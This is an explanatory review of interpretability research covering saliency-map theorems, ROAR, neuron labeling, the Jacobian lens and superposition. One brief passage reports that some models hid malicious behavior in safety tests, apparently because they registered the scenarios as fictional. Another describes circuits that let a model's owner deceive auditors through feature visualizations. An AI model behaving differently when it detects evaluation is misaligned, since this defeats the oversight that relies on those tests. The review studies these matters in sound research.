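Their main theorem covers every method that is both complete and linear. Linear here means that if a model simply adds up separate functions of its features, each feature gets the attribution it would get if its function were the whole model. Integrated gradients and SHAP have both properties. The theorem makes two assumptions:

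- The feature can vary continuously around its current value, and the reference lies at least partly outside the range the user is asking about. If the reference is the training data, one example outside that range is enough.
- The family of possible models is rich enough. For whatever behavior the user wants to test for, it must include models that behave that way inside the range and follow straight-line segments outside it. Ordinary neural networks of moderate size meet this condition.

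Suppose a user sees the attribution and has to decide whether the output rises or falls as the feature increases. Let the specificity be the chance of a correct answer when the output rises, and the sensitivity the chance of a correct answer when it falls, each taken for the least favorable model. A user who flips a coin scores 0.5 on both. One who always answers "falls" scores 0 and 1. The theorem says that no rule for turning attributions into answers can beat these strategies:

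$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

The proof works because completeness ties the attribution to the output at the reference, which may be far from the input and have no bearing on what happens nearby. Three functions of one variable, all with a reference of 0, are enough to show it:

| Function | Output at 0 | Output at 2 | Attribution at 2 | Behavior near 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
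| $\min(x, 1)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Flat |
| $x/2$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Rises |
| $\min(x, 3 - x)$ | 0 | 1 | 1 | Falls |

A user who knows only that the attribution is 1 cannot tell which function produced it. Bilodeau and colleagues showed that any behavior near the input is compatible with any attribution, because they can change the function outside that range to produce the attribution they want. Two models can therefore also be identical near the input and receive different attributions.

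This is a worst-case result, and trained networks might never resemble the functions in the proof. To try to address this, Bilodeau and colleagues analyzed a very simple family of models, $ax^n - x$ with $a$ drawn at random from a bell curve. They showed that under mild conditions the sign of the attribution at $x = 1$ disagrees with the sign of the true slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They also ran experiments on five tabular datasets, such as credit applications, and three datasets of small images, with ten trained networks for each.

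To get the true answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range. They then tested whether one could tell from the attributions if raising the feature would raise the output, which is what a rejected loan applicant wants to know, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every test. Three simpler methods did much better on some of the tasks with tabular data: plain gradients, SmoothGrad (which averages the gradients of many noisy copies of the input) and LIME (which fits a linear model to such copies). On images, every method was near chance. The image result is weaker evidence against saliency maps, because each feature was a single pixel and people read the maps by region.

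The theorem does not cover some tasks. If the model is linear, all these methods describe it correctly. If the question concerns a small enough change, the plain gradient provably answers it, while integrated gradients and SHAP can still fail. Anyone who can run the model can also change the feature repeatedly and look at the output. Suppose a model's output never changes faster than its input, and we want to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%. By Bilodeau and colleagues' formula, five random trials detect such a sensitivity $1 - 0.6^5 \approx 92\%$ of the time, with no false alarms. The number of trials needed grows exponentially with the number of features changed together, reaching about 20,000 for ten features.

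Correlated features cause a separate problem, which *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) sets out with a machine-checked proof. If income and postal code carry much the same information, one model may rely on income and an equally accurate one on postal code. No single ranking of the features can then be faithful to both models, so a faithful ranking will change if retraining produces the other model.

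### Removing the important pixels

Another test erases the pixels that a map ranks highest and measures how far the network's accuracy falls. It has the same flaw as Binder and colleagues' blurring test, because networks do badly on unnatural images. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured this effect in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. ResNet-50, an image classifier, was 76.68% accurate on ImageNet, but its accuracy fell to 0.5% when they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with the average color. A new network trained on the damaged images reached 63.53%. Most of the useful information was therefore still there, and the original network had failed because the damaged images were unlike those it was trained on.

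Their benchmark, ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), therefore trains new networks on the altered images. For each method, they ranked the pixels of every training and test image by estimated importance, erased the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90%, and trained five networks from scratch. They did this for ImageNet and for collections of food and bird photographs.

Erasing the pixels that gradients, integrated gradients or guided backpropagation ranked highest reduced accuracy less than erasing random pixels did, on all three datasets and at every fraction of pixels erased. These methods also did no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad did worse than random selection too, but two of its variants did much better than random: SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradients before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance. Hooker and colleagues could not explain why such a small change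 in the formula made such a large difference. Squaring the gradients without averaging them helped only slightly.

Part of the explanation may be that ROAR gives smooth maps better scores. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps. In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021), smoothing one method's maps raised its score to Grad-CAM's level. A network can infer one missing pixel from its neighbors but not a whole missing head. Smoothness isn't the whole explanation, though, because random pixels are the most scattered of all and gradients still scored worse. The shape of the erased area may also help the new network, since erasing a bird's outline leaves a gap in the shape of a bird.

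ROAR also tests new networks, so it gives only indirect evidence about what the original one relied on. It is a poor way to choose between two methods with similar scores. But if a method meant to find the important pixels does worse than random choice, there is good reason to doubt that it finds them.

### Finding what a model should not have learned

Much of the reputation of saliency methods comes from exposing models that rely on shortcuts. In a 2016 example, LIME showed that a classifier recognized wolves by the snow behind them. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, asked whether these methods can expose a shortcut when nobody knows what to look for.

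They trained networks on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and dog photographs. In some training sets, they added an irrelevant signal, such as a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background, to the images of one class. They counted a network as reliant on the signal if adding it moved more than 85% of other images into that class, and as normal if it moved fewer than 10%.

They then drew maps for tagged images and compared them with an ideal map that marks only the tag. Each cell below gives the similarity as two SSIM scores, where identical maps would score 1. The left score is for networks that rely on the tag, and the right score is for networks that ignore it.

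| Method | Hand X-rays | Knee X-rays | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.65 / 0.56 | 0.51 / 0.42 | 0.71 / 0.76 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 / 0.53 | 0.49 / 0.48 | 0.76 / 0.73 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.67 / 0.46 | 0.47 / 0.41 | 0.79 / 0.77 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 / 0.61 | 0.76 / 0.63 | 0.88 / 0.81 |

The maps mark the tag when a network relies on it, but they often mark it almost as strongly when the network ignores it. For dog breeds, plain gradients marked the tag slightly more strongly in the networks that ignored it than in those that relied on it. None of the methods reliably detected the blurred background.

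An engineer who doesn't know about the tag may look only at untagged images, where a saliency map has no tag to highlight. On those images, for every method except guided backpropagation, the maps of tag-reliant and normal networks had similarities of 0.32 to 0.42, which are weak by Adebayo and colleagues' own rule of thumb. The maps did differ, but an engineer with only one network can't make that comparison.

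Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model, to rate whether they would recommend a dog breed classifier for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Among people who were not warned about irrelevant signals, those who saw only the classifier's predictions gave a flawed classifier a median rating of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps gave it 3, and gave a sound classifier 4. Warning people did not change either rating of the flawed classifier. The only median below 3 came from people who were warned and used TCAV, which measures how much an output depends on a concept the user chooses in advance. The SmoothGrad maps made people somewhat more doubtful, but not enough to reject a model that was using the wrong evidence.

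*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022), however, proposed a different measure for the same situation and concluded that some explanation methods may detect unknown signals. Both results could be right, because a measure computed over many maps can pick up differences that a person looking at a few would miss. In a large 2021 user study, which Adebayo and colleagues cite, saliency maps helped people no more than the most similar training images did.

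Doctors often want a saliency map to show where the disease is. In 2022, Saporta and colleagues compared seven saliency methods with radiologists on chest X-rays. Grad-CAM located disease best, but all seven did significantly worse than the radiologists, and Grad-CAM was furthest behind on findings that were small or had complicated shapes. This is good evidence against using the maps to find disease, but weaker evidence that they misdescribe the model, because a faithful map of a classifier that relies on a hospital tag would mark the tag and score badly.

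### Gradients between a network's own parts

Researchers still use gradients to assign importance, but many now apply them to a network's internal activations. Suppose we want to know which activations led a language model to answer "Paris". We can replace one activation with its value on a different prompt, run the rest of the network and see whether the answer changes, but this takes a separate run for every activation. Attribution patching uses the gradient to estimate all the effects at once:

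$$\text{change in output} \approx \frac{\partial F}{\partial a}\,(a_{\text{new}} - a)$$

The estimate can be badly wrong. For $\min(x, 1)$, it predicts no change when $x$ goes from 2 to 0, but the output falls by 1. Researchers can still use it to pick promising candidates, because it predicts the effect of a specific intervention that anyone can carry out and test directly.

The Jacobian lens, introduced by Gurnee and colleagues (2026) in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, uses gradients to read a model's intermediate layers. For each token, a language model keeps a list of numbers called the residual stream, which every layer reads and updates. After the last layer, a matrix $W_U$ turns this list into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The Jacobian is the full table of gradients showing how each number in the list $h_\ell$ at layer $\ell$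 affects each number in the final lists, at the same token $t$ and all later tokens $t'$. Gurnee and colleagues averaged it over token positions and a thousand prompts, and then used the average in place of all the remaining layers:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right], \qquad \text{lens}(h_\ell) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h_\ell)\big)$$

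The lens outputs a ranked list of words that the activation tends to make the model say, now or later. Averaging is supposed to remove effects specific to one prompt and keep the model's general tendency to mention a concept. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to count to five and introspect, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which were in neither the prompt nor the answer.

A list of plausible words could mislead people just as a plausible picture did. The main difference is that each word corresponds to a direction in the activations, which researchers can change to see what happens. Gurnee and colleagues swapped the amounts of two such directions while leaving the rest of the activation unchanged, and in other experiments they removed directions. In safety tests, words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the lens, and removing their directions could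 bring out malicious behavior that otherwise stayed hidden. This suggests that the words had something to do with how the model was working. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, notes that earlier lenses were of little use for interventions.

The claim has also become narrower. Saliency maps were meant to explain to anyone, including a doctor or a loan applicant, why a network gave a particular output, whereas the lens gives researchers a list of concepts to test. Bilodeau and colleagues' theorem does not cover the lens, because the lens's readings need not add up to a difference from a reference output. Still, an averaged gradient is only a rough guide to a large change such as exchanging two concepts, so researchers have to run the experiment to check. Yan, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, found that the readings mostly reflect a few concepts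 and a short stretch of upcoming text.

The J-lens's readings are mostly uninterpretable in roughly the first third of a model's layers. *R-Lens making J-Lens more faithful on early layers* reports clearer readings from the R-lens, which changes the backward pass to follow layerwise relevance propagation. Sundararajan and colleagues had rejected that technique in 2017 because it can give different attributions to two networks that compute the same function. Its new users care more about whether it finds the right concepts. For the J++ lens, Ayonrinde and Lindsey also sort activations into clusters, fit a Jacobian to each, and learn weights that mostly discard the clusters with poor readings. Guided backpropagation got its sharp pictures by discarding information too, so the choice of test matters a good deal. Ayonrinde and Lindsey checked how reliably each lens surfaced the intermediate steps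 of a model's reasoning, and the J++ lens did better than both the J-lens and the R-lens.

The evidence is mixed. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the Jacobian lens did worse on a small, old model than the logit lens, a simpler method that applies $W_U$ directly to an intermediate layer. That test fitted the lens on far fewer sequences than the thousand used originally, but increasing the number from 30 to 150 made almost no difference. Other researchers already use the lens as a tool. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026), for instance, uses it to describe the directions it studies in words. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* predicts that the lens will be useful mainly for suggesting hypotheses, and that it will miss important things and produce many false positives, some because people misread the words.

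## Neuron labels: are they accurate?

Unlike a saliency map, which describes how a network handled one input, a neuron label describes what activates a neuron on any input, so it can be tested on new inputs. If the label is "dogs", new pictures of dogs should activate the neuron and pictures of teapots should not. But people usually write labels after looking at a neuron's strongest activations, and some of the best-known scores judge labels mostly on those activations too.

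### Examples, synthetic images and overlap scores

The simplest way to label a neuron is to run a large collection of inputs through the network, pick out those that activate the neuron most strongly, and write down what they have in common. Feature visualization instead creates an input by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the pixels to raise the neuron's activation. The result might be a picture full of feathers. Either way, a person has to decide what the pictures show.

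Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced that judgment with a measurement. They assembled images in which people had marked the pixels belonging to over a thousand concepts, including colors, textures, objects and parts of objects. They then tested the units (single filters) of convolutional networks. For each unit $k$, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of locations. They enlarged its grid of activations to the size of the image $x$ and called the region above that level $M_k(x)$. If $L_c(x)$ is the region that people marked as concept $c$, the unit's score for that concept is the shared area divided by the area that either region covers, added up over all the images:

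$$\mathrm{IoU}_{k,c} = \frac{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cap L_c(x)|}{\sum_x |M_k(x)\cup L_c(x)|}$$

A unit counts as a detector if its best score exceeds 0.04, and that concept becomes its label.

This is a low bar, since a unit and a concept that each cover 100 pixels need to share only 8 of them ($8/192 \approx 0.042$). *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (2023) points out that even in the network that Bau and colleagues rated most interpretable, only a small fraction of units clear this bar. This is partly because of how the score is designed. A unit that marks 0.5% of the pixels can't score above 0.1 for a concept that covers 5% of them, even if every pixel it marks is correct. For the same reason, the score reflects only the unit's strongest activations.

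Bau and colleagues also asked online workers whether the labels described the image regions that activated each unit most. In the last convolutional layer of AlexNet, an early image classifier, the workers accepted 71% of the automatic labels and 91% of labels written by people. In the first layer, they accepted 37% of the automatic labels and 82% of the human ones. These figures cover only units that people had already found interpretable (194 of 256 in the last layer).

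"Network Dissection" rotated the activations of one layer in an image classifier, replacing its 256 neurons with 256 random directions. The rotation lost no information, and a suitably adjusted network could classify images exactly as before, but the number of distinct concepts with a detector fell by 80%. In this network at least, the neurons were much easier to label than random directions through the same activations.

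### Explain, simulate and score

Network Dissection can find only the concepts on its list. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), at OpenAI, used a language model to write labels in ordinary English. The idea came from Cammarata, who would reopen the case for single neurons three years later. They applied it to GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion weights and 307,200 neurons, in three steps:

1. Explain. GPT-4 reads the five excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly, each 64 tokens long and with the activations written in, and produces a short label.
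2. Simulate. GPT-4 then sees only the label and some other excerpts, and predicts the neuron's activation on every token.
3. Score. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations. A perfect prediction scores 1 and an uninformative one scores about 0.

A label's score depends heavily on which excerpts are used to test it. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) describes two versions of the test, one with five random excerpts and one that adds five of the excerpts that activate the neuron most strongly. Most neurons are seldom active, so random excerpts may contain almost nothing to predict. Adding top excerpts solves that problem but rewards labels that fit only the strongest activations.

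OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8, and that most of them were "not very interesting". A later audit counted about 1,700. Between 0.3% and 0.6% of the neurons therefore met OpenAI's standard for a label that accounts for most of a neuron's strongest activity. The average score was 0.15, according to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), and scores fell in deeper layers. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) note in *Automated Interpretability* that scores also fell sharply as the model under study got larger. Labels written by people did better than GPT-4's but still scored low, so poor writing by GPT-4 was only part of the problem, and some neurons may have no short description in English.

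A good correlation also doesn't show that a label captures what matters to the network. To test this, the OpenAI team replaced a neuron's real activations with the simulated ones and measured how much the model's output changed:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1-\frac{\text{change in output with simulated activations}}{\text{change in output with the neuron's average activation}}$$

A score of 1 means the simulated activations work as well as the real ones, and 0 means they work no better than a constant. This test takes a lot of compute, and the team mostly relied on correlation after finding that the two measures agreed reasonably well.

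They also searched layer 10 for directions that were easy to label. The directions they found had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. But the search directly maximized this score, so the gain is weak evidence that directions are better units than neurons.

### What the strongest activations leave out

Suppose a neuron has the label "chess" and we run 100,000 tokens of text through the model. (The counts here are invented.) The text contains 250 tokens about chess, and 200 of them activate the neuron. Another 800 tokens, on many other subjects, also activate it, mostly weakly. The 20 strongest activations are all on chess tokens, so anyone who looks only at those will think the label is perfect.

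Precision is the share of inputs fitting the label that activate the neuron, here $200/250 = 0.80$. Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the label, here $200/1000 = 0.20$. The label fits all of the top 20 activations but misses 800 of the other 980. Both numbers depend on how strong an activation has to be before we count it:

| What counts as active | Active tokens | Of these, about chess | Precision | Recall |
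|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any activation above zero | 1,000 | 200 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| More than half the maximum | 60 | 54 | 0.22 | 0.90 |
| The 20 strongest | 20 | 20 | 0.08 | 1.00 |

A monitor that flagged chess whenever the neuron activated would be wrong four times out of five. Raising the threshold to half the neuron's maximum activation would make nine out of ten flags correct, but the monitor would miss 196 of the 250 chess tokens. OpenAI's score would reflect little of this because five random excerpts contain only 320 tokens, about three of which would activate the neuron.

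In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues measured precision and recall for 300 of OpenAI's labels, all with scores of at least 0.8. To test precision, they had GPT-3.5 write sentences containing words or phrases that fitted each label. To test recall, they searched a large body of text for passages that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fitted the label. They checked the results by hand and removed ambiguous cases.

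Even among the labels that GPT-4 rated best, average precision was 0.64 and average recall was 0.50. On average, over a third of the inputs that fit a label failed to activate its neuron, and half of the inputs that activated the neuron did not fit the label. For example, a neuron labeled "days of the week" did not activate on one "Thursday" but activated in a sentence about Philadelphia. The labels were still far better than chance, since their F1 score was 0.56, compared with zero when labels and neurons were paired randomly.

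OpenAI's score missed these errors because rare words seldom turn up in a random excerpt. Huang and colleagues imagine a neuron that is active only on "2000" but is labeled "years 2000 and 2001". The label's precision is 0.5. If one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the chance that it appears in any of five random excerpts is about 0.5%, and if it doesn't appear, the label can get a perfect score. Among the 300 labels, OpenAI's score had a correlation of −0.1 with F1, so users can't rely on it to choose among the top labels. All 300 came from the narrow band above 0.8, so this result doesn't show whether the score is useful over its full range.

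Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero, which is a strict test if weak activations have little effect. Vague labels also caused problems. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contained the phrase "related to", and it is hard to say whether "pizza and related food items" includes mozzarella or lasagna.

### The same neuron on different datasets

A label can also fail because the examples behind it all came from one dataset. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021), Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues looked for the sentences that most strongly activated neuron 221 in BERT's last layer. The top sentences from Quora were questions about the meaning of song lyrics. Those from one set of Wikipedia passages were about historical events and tended to begin with a date. In those from novels, characters were taking documents, business cards and walkie-talkies out of briefcases and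 pockets. Each set would have justified a different label with apparent confidence.

Two annotators inspected sets of ten sentences without knowing whether each set had strongly activated a neuron, strongly activated a random direction, or been drawn at random. Both found a pattern in 80% of the sets for neurons, 82% of the sets for random directions and 14% of the sets drawn at random. A typical neuron showed 2.5 different patterns across four datasets.

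"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" gives a geometric explanation for why the same direction can seem to have different meanings in different datasets. BERT places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest along any direction are often neighbors and have something in common, whether or not the direction itself has a meaning. Each dataset occupies its own region of activation space, so the furthest sentences in another dataset have something else in common. The annotators' eagerness to find patterns also played a part. One found an average of 1.6 patterns per direction, while another found 0.56.

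Some neurons did have a consistent relationship to particular words. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five equal groups by each neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common across the groups. Within a single dataset, this held for 23% to 30% of neuron-word pairs, compared with 1.7% by chance. It held in all four datasets for 1.9% of pairs, a small share but far more than chance would produce in four datasets at once.

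The finding that random directions looked as meaningful as neurons may not contradict Bau and colleagues' rotation test, because the BERT "neurons" were a different kind of unit. They were the 768 numbers that the model outputs for a marker token, used here as a summary of the whole sentence. They aren't neurons that each apply their own function to a weighted sum, so there was less reason to expect them to line up with concepts. The warning about using one dataset applies to both kinds.

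### Manipulated feature visualizations

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that a network's owner can make feature visualization produce almost any picture. They built a circuit that takes a neuron $F$ active on feathers, a neuron $D$ active on donuts, and a small classifier $E$ that outputs 1 for natural photographs and 0 for the synthetic images that appear during visualization. With a large constant $k$, the circuit amounts to

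$$A = \max(0,\ D - kE) + \max\big(0,\ F - k(1-E)\big)$$

On a photograph, the first term is zero and $A$ behaves like the feather neuron. During visualization, the second term is zero and the picture shows a donut. Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to every neuron in the last layer of Inception-V1, an image classifier. This let them shuffle the pictures among the neurons or replace them with the Mona Lisa, while accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. In ResNet-50, they used extra filters that stay inactive on natural images to make all 512 units of a layer produce nearly the same picture, with no loss of accuracy.

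An auditor who receives a model from a company with something to hide therefore can't rely on these pictures. Few people expect such tampering in ordinary research, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked an unmodified Inception-V1. They generated a picture for each class, fed it back into the network, and compared the activations with those for real photographs. In the first two thirds of the layers, the generated picture resembled photographs of its class about as little as photographs of other classes did. Similarity rose only in the last third. Differences in the early layers might be harmless, because a synthetic cat needn't have realistic textures. Differences in the middle layers are harder to dismiss, because those layers supposedly respond to parts of objects.

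The underlying problem is that we can infer little about a function from its highest point. Geirhos and colleagues proved that even if we know a neuron's maximum and minimum, and the inputs that produce them, we can't always tell whether another input will give a value closer to the maximum or the minimum. This holds for neural networks in general and even for convex functions. It is a worst-case result, like the impossibility theorem for saliency maps, so real neurons may be easier to predict. Geirhos and colleagues recommend using the pictures to suggest hypotheses but not to confirm them.

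### Whether the network uses labeled neurons

A perfectly accurate label could still describe a neuron that the network hardly needs. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, asked whether the neurons that look clearest to people are also the most important. For each unit, they compared the average activation for its favorite class, $\mu_{\max}$, with the average for all other classes:

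$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max}-\mu_{-\max}}{\mu_{\max}+\mu_{-\max}}$$

"On the importance of single directions for generalization" tested whether networks rely most on their selective units, which respond much more strongly to one class than to others. A unit that averages 0.9 on ships and 0.1 on everything else has a selectivity of 0.8. The experiment set each unit to zero in turn and measured how much worse the network did on test images. In a network for handwritten digits, the correlation between selectivity and damage was 0.095. In one for small photographs in ten categories, it was −0.428, mostly because of the early layers, so deleting more selective units tended to do less damage. In an ImageNet classifier, deleting selective units did no more damage than deleting others.

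This result undermines the habit of displaying a network's clearest neurons as if they were its most important parts, but later evidence complicates the picture. *Selectivity considered harmful* (2020) cites a study that confirmed the result for units deleted one at a time. Deleting many units together, however, gave signs that selectivity helps the network, perhaps because of redundancy. Another study it cites found that deleting units selective for the angle of an edge does more damage than deleting less selective ones. According to *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023), selective units also matter during the first stages of training, which a deletion test on a finished network can't reveal. Morcos and colleagues noted that they had tested selectivity for classes such as "ship" and not for features such as curves, which many labels describe.

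Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's labels more directly. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should continue with 2024. If a set of neurons encodes the year, giving those neurons the activations they have for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. They used this kind of swap on tasks such as converting miles to kilometers, changing the tense of verbs and naming capitals. They swapped the neurons whose labels best matched the concept being tested, and compared the results with those from swapping the same number of random neurons.

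On most tasks, using the labels to choose which neurons to edit worked no better than choosing at random. Labels about numbers did somewhat better. Neurons chosen by measuring which ones were active on the relevant words did far better than either set of labels, and in the first layer the top 20% of these accounted for 80% of the effect. That method used the test inputs, which gave it an advantage, but its success shows that influential neurons existed and the labels did not identify them. Huang and colleagues found no task on which changing a single neuron changed the answer.

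### Labels in 2025 and 2026

Feldhus and Kopf (2025) report in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* that OpenAI's correlation score is still the most widespread automatic test. They object that nobody can tell whether a high score reflects a good label or a simulator that is good at spotting patterns. Some alternatives they list don't use a simulator. One compares a neuron's activations on texts that fit the label with its activations on texts that don't. Another changes the neuron's activation and checks whether the output changes as the label implies.

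Several newer methods address specific faults. MAIA, an agent that Atkinson and Feucht describe, labels image neurons by proposing a label, creating or editing images to test it, checking the activations and trying again. It can therefore find counterexamples that a list of top images would never contain. *Beyond Top Activations* (2026) presents a way for crowd workers to judge labels on more than the strongest activations. The expected error of its correlation scores is around 20% to 25%, which is too large to distinguish two labels of similar quality.

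*NeuronScope* (2026) addresses polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated things. It sorts the texts that activate a neuron into groups and writes a label for each group. This should raise recall, since one label for chess and another for tennis scores will cover more activations than either alone. But enough labels could cover almost any collection of texts, so each label needs its own test of precision.

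The dependence on datasets is harder to remove. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) tried to avoid it by starting from a neuron's weights. Multiplying a weight vector by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, as the logit lens does with activations, gives a score for every token. If the neuron serves one clear concept, a few tokens should get extreme scores and the rest should get scores near the average. Scores distributed this way have high kurtosis. The paper's method, ROTATE, looks for a direction close to the original weights whose token scores have high kurtosis, hides the tokens responsible, and repeats the search up to 50 times. A language model then describes each direction.

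Avrahamy and colleagues tested descriptions of 100 random neurons from each of two layers in both Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. For each description, a language model wrote 40 texts that fitted it and 40 that did not. The description passed if the fitting texts activated the neuron significantly more on average. ROTATE's descriptions scored between 0.46 and 0.71, depending on the model and layer, compared with 0.33 to 0.49 for descriptions taken from sparse autoencoders and 0.17 to 0.25 for random ones. In direct comparisons, complete neuron descriptions built from ROTATE's partial ones won two to three times as often as those from earlier methods.

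These results are better evidence than OpenAI's in one respect, because the neurons were a random sample and not the best few in a thousand. But the test is easier than Huang and colleagues', since a description can pass even if the neuron stays inactive on a large share of the texts that fit it. The method finds its directions without any text, but it still uses a dataset to describe them, because the language model that writes the descriptions sees the top-activating examples as well as the tokens. There is clearer progress on causation. Removing one direction from a neuron's weights selectively disabled the matching activations, or the neuron's tendency to promote the matching concept. This shows that the direction controls part of what the neuron does, but not that the network needs the neuron for any task.

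Better tests of neuron labels help only if people run them. Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the insides of models, lists two labels for the same neuron in GPT-2 Small. The label generated by GPT-4-turbo is "words that indicate personal names or locations", and the one generated by GPT-5 refers to mentions of a particular basketball player and strings of repeated numerals. The site shows no score for either label.

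## Were neurons abandoned for the right reason?

Researchers gave up on neurons partly because the labels were poor. By 2023, many also thought they knew why the labels were poor, and their explanation implied that better labeling wouldn't help, so they moved on to directions and sparse autoencoders. Since late 2025, several teams have re-examined that explanation and found it weaker than it had seemed.

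### From odd neurons to superposition

A well-known polysemantic neuron in the image classifier InceptionV1 responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. In *Zoom In* (2020), Olah, Cammarata and colleagues also described a circuit (a group of connected neurons that do a job together) in which a car detector in one layer appeared to spread into a set of dog neurons in the next. They suggested that the network was storing "car" in neurons that mainly did something else, which they called superposition.

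A feature is a property of the input, such as a curve or the use of Korean. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network stores more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. If this is right, each neuron helps represent many features, and even a perfect labeler could not describe it briefly.

Neurons looked harder to interpret in language models than in image classifiers. A language model's neurons are in its multilayer perceptron (MLP) layers, which alternate with attention layers. In 2022, researchers writing in the Transformer Circuits Thread, Anthropic's online interpretability journal, called the failure to understand MLP layers a major obstacle and offered superposition as one plausible explanation.

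### Three features in two dimensions

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, built small networks in which superposition definitely happens. Each network squeezes a list of feature values $x$ into a shorter list $h$ and then tries to recover the original:

$$h = Wx, \qquad x' = \max(0,\ W^\top h + b)$$

Column $W_i$ of the matrix $W$ is the direction that stores feature $i$. With three equally important features and only two dimensions, the best way to store all three is an equilateral triangle:

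$$W_1 = (1,\ 0), \quad W_2 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ \tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right), \quad W_3 = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\ -\tfrac{\sqrt{3}}{2}\right)$$

Any two of these directions are 120 degrees apart, so their overlap is $W_i \cdot W_j = \cos 120° = -0.5$. Let $b$ be zero, and let each feature be either 0 or 1:

| Active features | $W^\top h$ | Recovered values |
|---|---|---|
| 1 only | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
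| 1 and 2 | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| 1, 2 and 3 | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The network recovers a single active feature perfectly, because that feature's overlaps with the others are negative and the network sets negative values to zero. Two active features halve each other, and three cancel out.

The triangle has the lower error only when the features are rare enough. If each is active independently with probability $p$, the triangle's average squared error is $1.5p^2(1+p)$. The network could instead give features 1 and 2 a dimension each and always guess $p$ for feature 3, which has an error of $p(1-p)$. The triangle's error is smaller when $p$ is below $1/3$, and about 65 times smaller at $p = 0.01$. Elhage and colleagues note that storing more features than there are dimensions is never worthwhile without the step that removes negative values.

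Suppose the two dimensions are neurons. The first has a value of 1 for feature 1 and −0.5 for each of the others, so it responds to all three and looks polysemantic, even though each feature has a definite direction. This made it natural to search for directions instead of labeling neurons. But the toy networks show only that superposition is possible and sometimes efficient. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was "very unclear what to generalize to real networks".

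### The 2023 ratings

A year later, the search for directions produced an impressive result. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) studied a language model with a single MLP layer of 512 neurons, one of which responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained a sparse autoencoder on the layer's activations to obtain a dictionary of directions. One team member then rated how interpretable 412 ranges of activation were, on a scale that went up to 14, without knowing which came from dictionary items and which from neurons. The median score was 12 for dictionary items and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that the rater could not form a hypothesis about what the unit responded to.

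The ratings covered weak activations as well as strong ones, so they avoided the worst fault of earlier labeling. But they came from one person looking at one very small model, and they couldn't show why the neurons were so hard to describe. *Towards Monosemanticity* itself contains evidence that superposition was not the only reason.

Bricken and colleagues had also tried training models with extremely sparse activations, even allowing only one neuron to be active at a time. That rules out superposition, but individual neurons could still be polysemantic. Suppose a model has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four equally common contexts, A to D, each call for a different next word. If the neuron is on only for A, the model predicts A's word perfectly and otherwise gives the other three words equal probability, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If the neuron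 is on for both A and B, the model always gives two words equal probability, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so training favors the neuron with two meanings.

The Anthropic paper that did most to popularize sparse autoencoders as a remedy for one cause of polysemantic neurons thus also described a second cause. The second calls for a different remedy, since if a neuron groups A with B because it has to be coarse, there may be no hidden "A" direction for a sparse autoencoder to recover.

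### A fairer baseline

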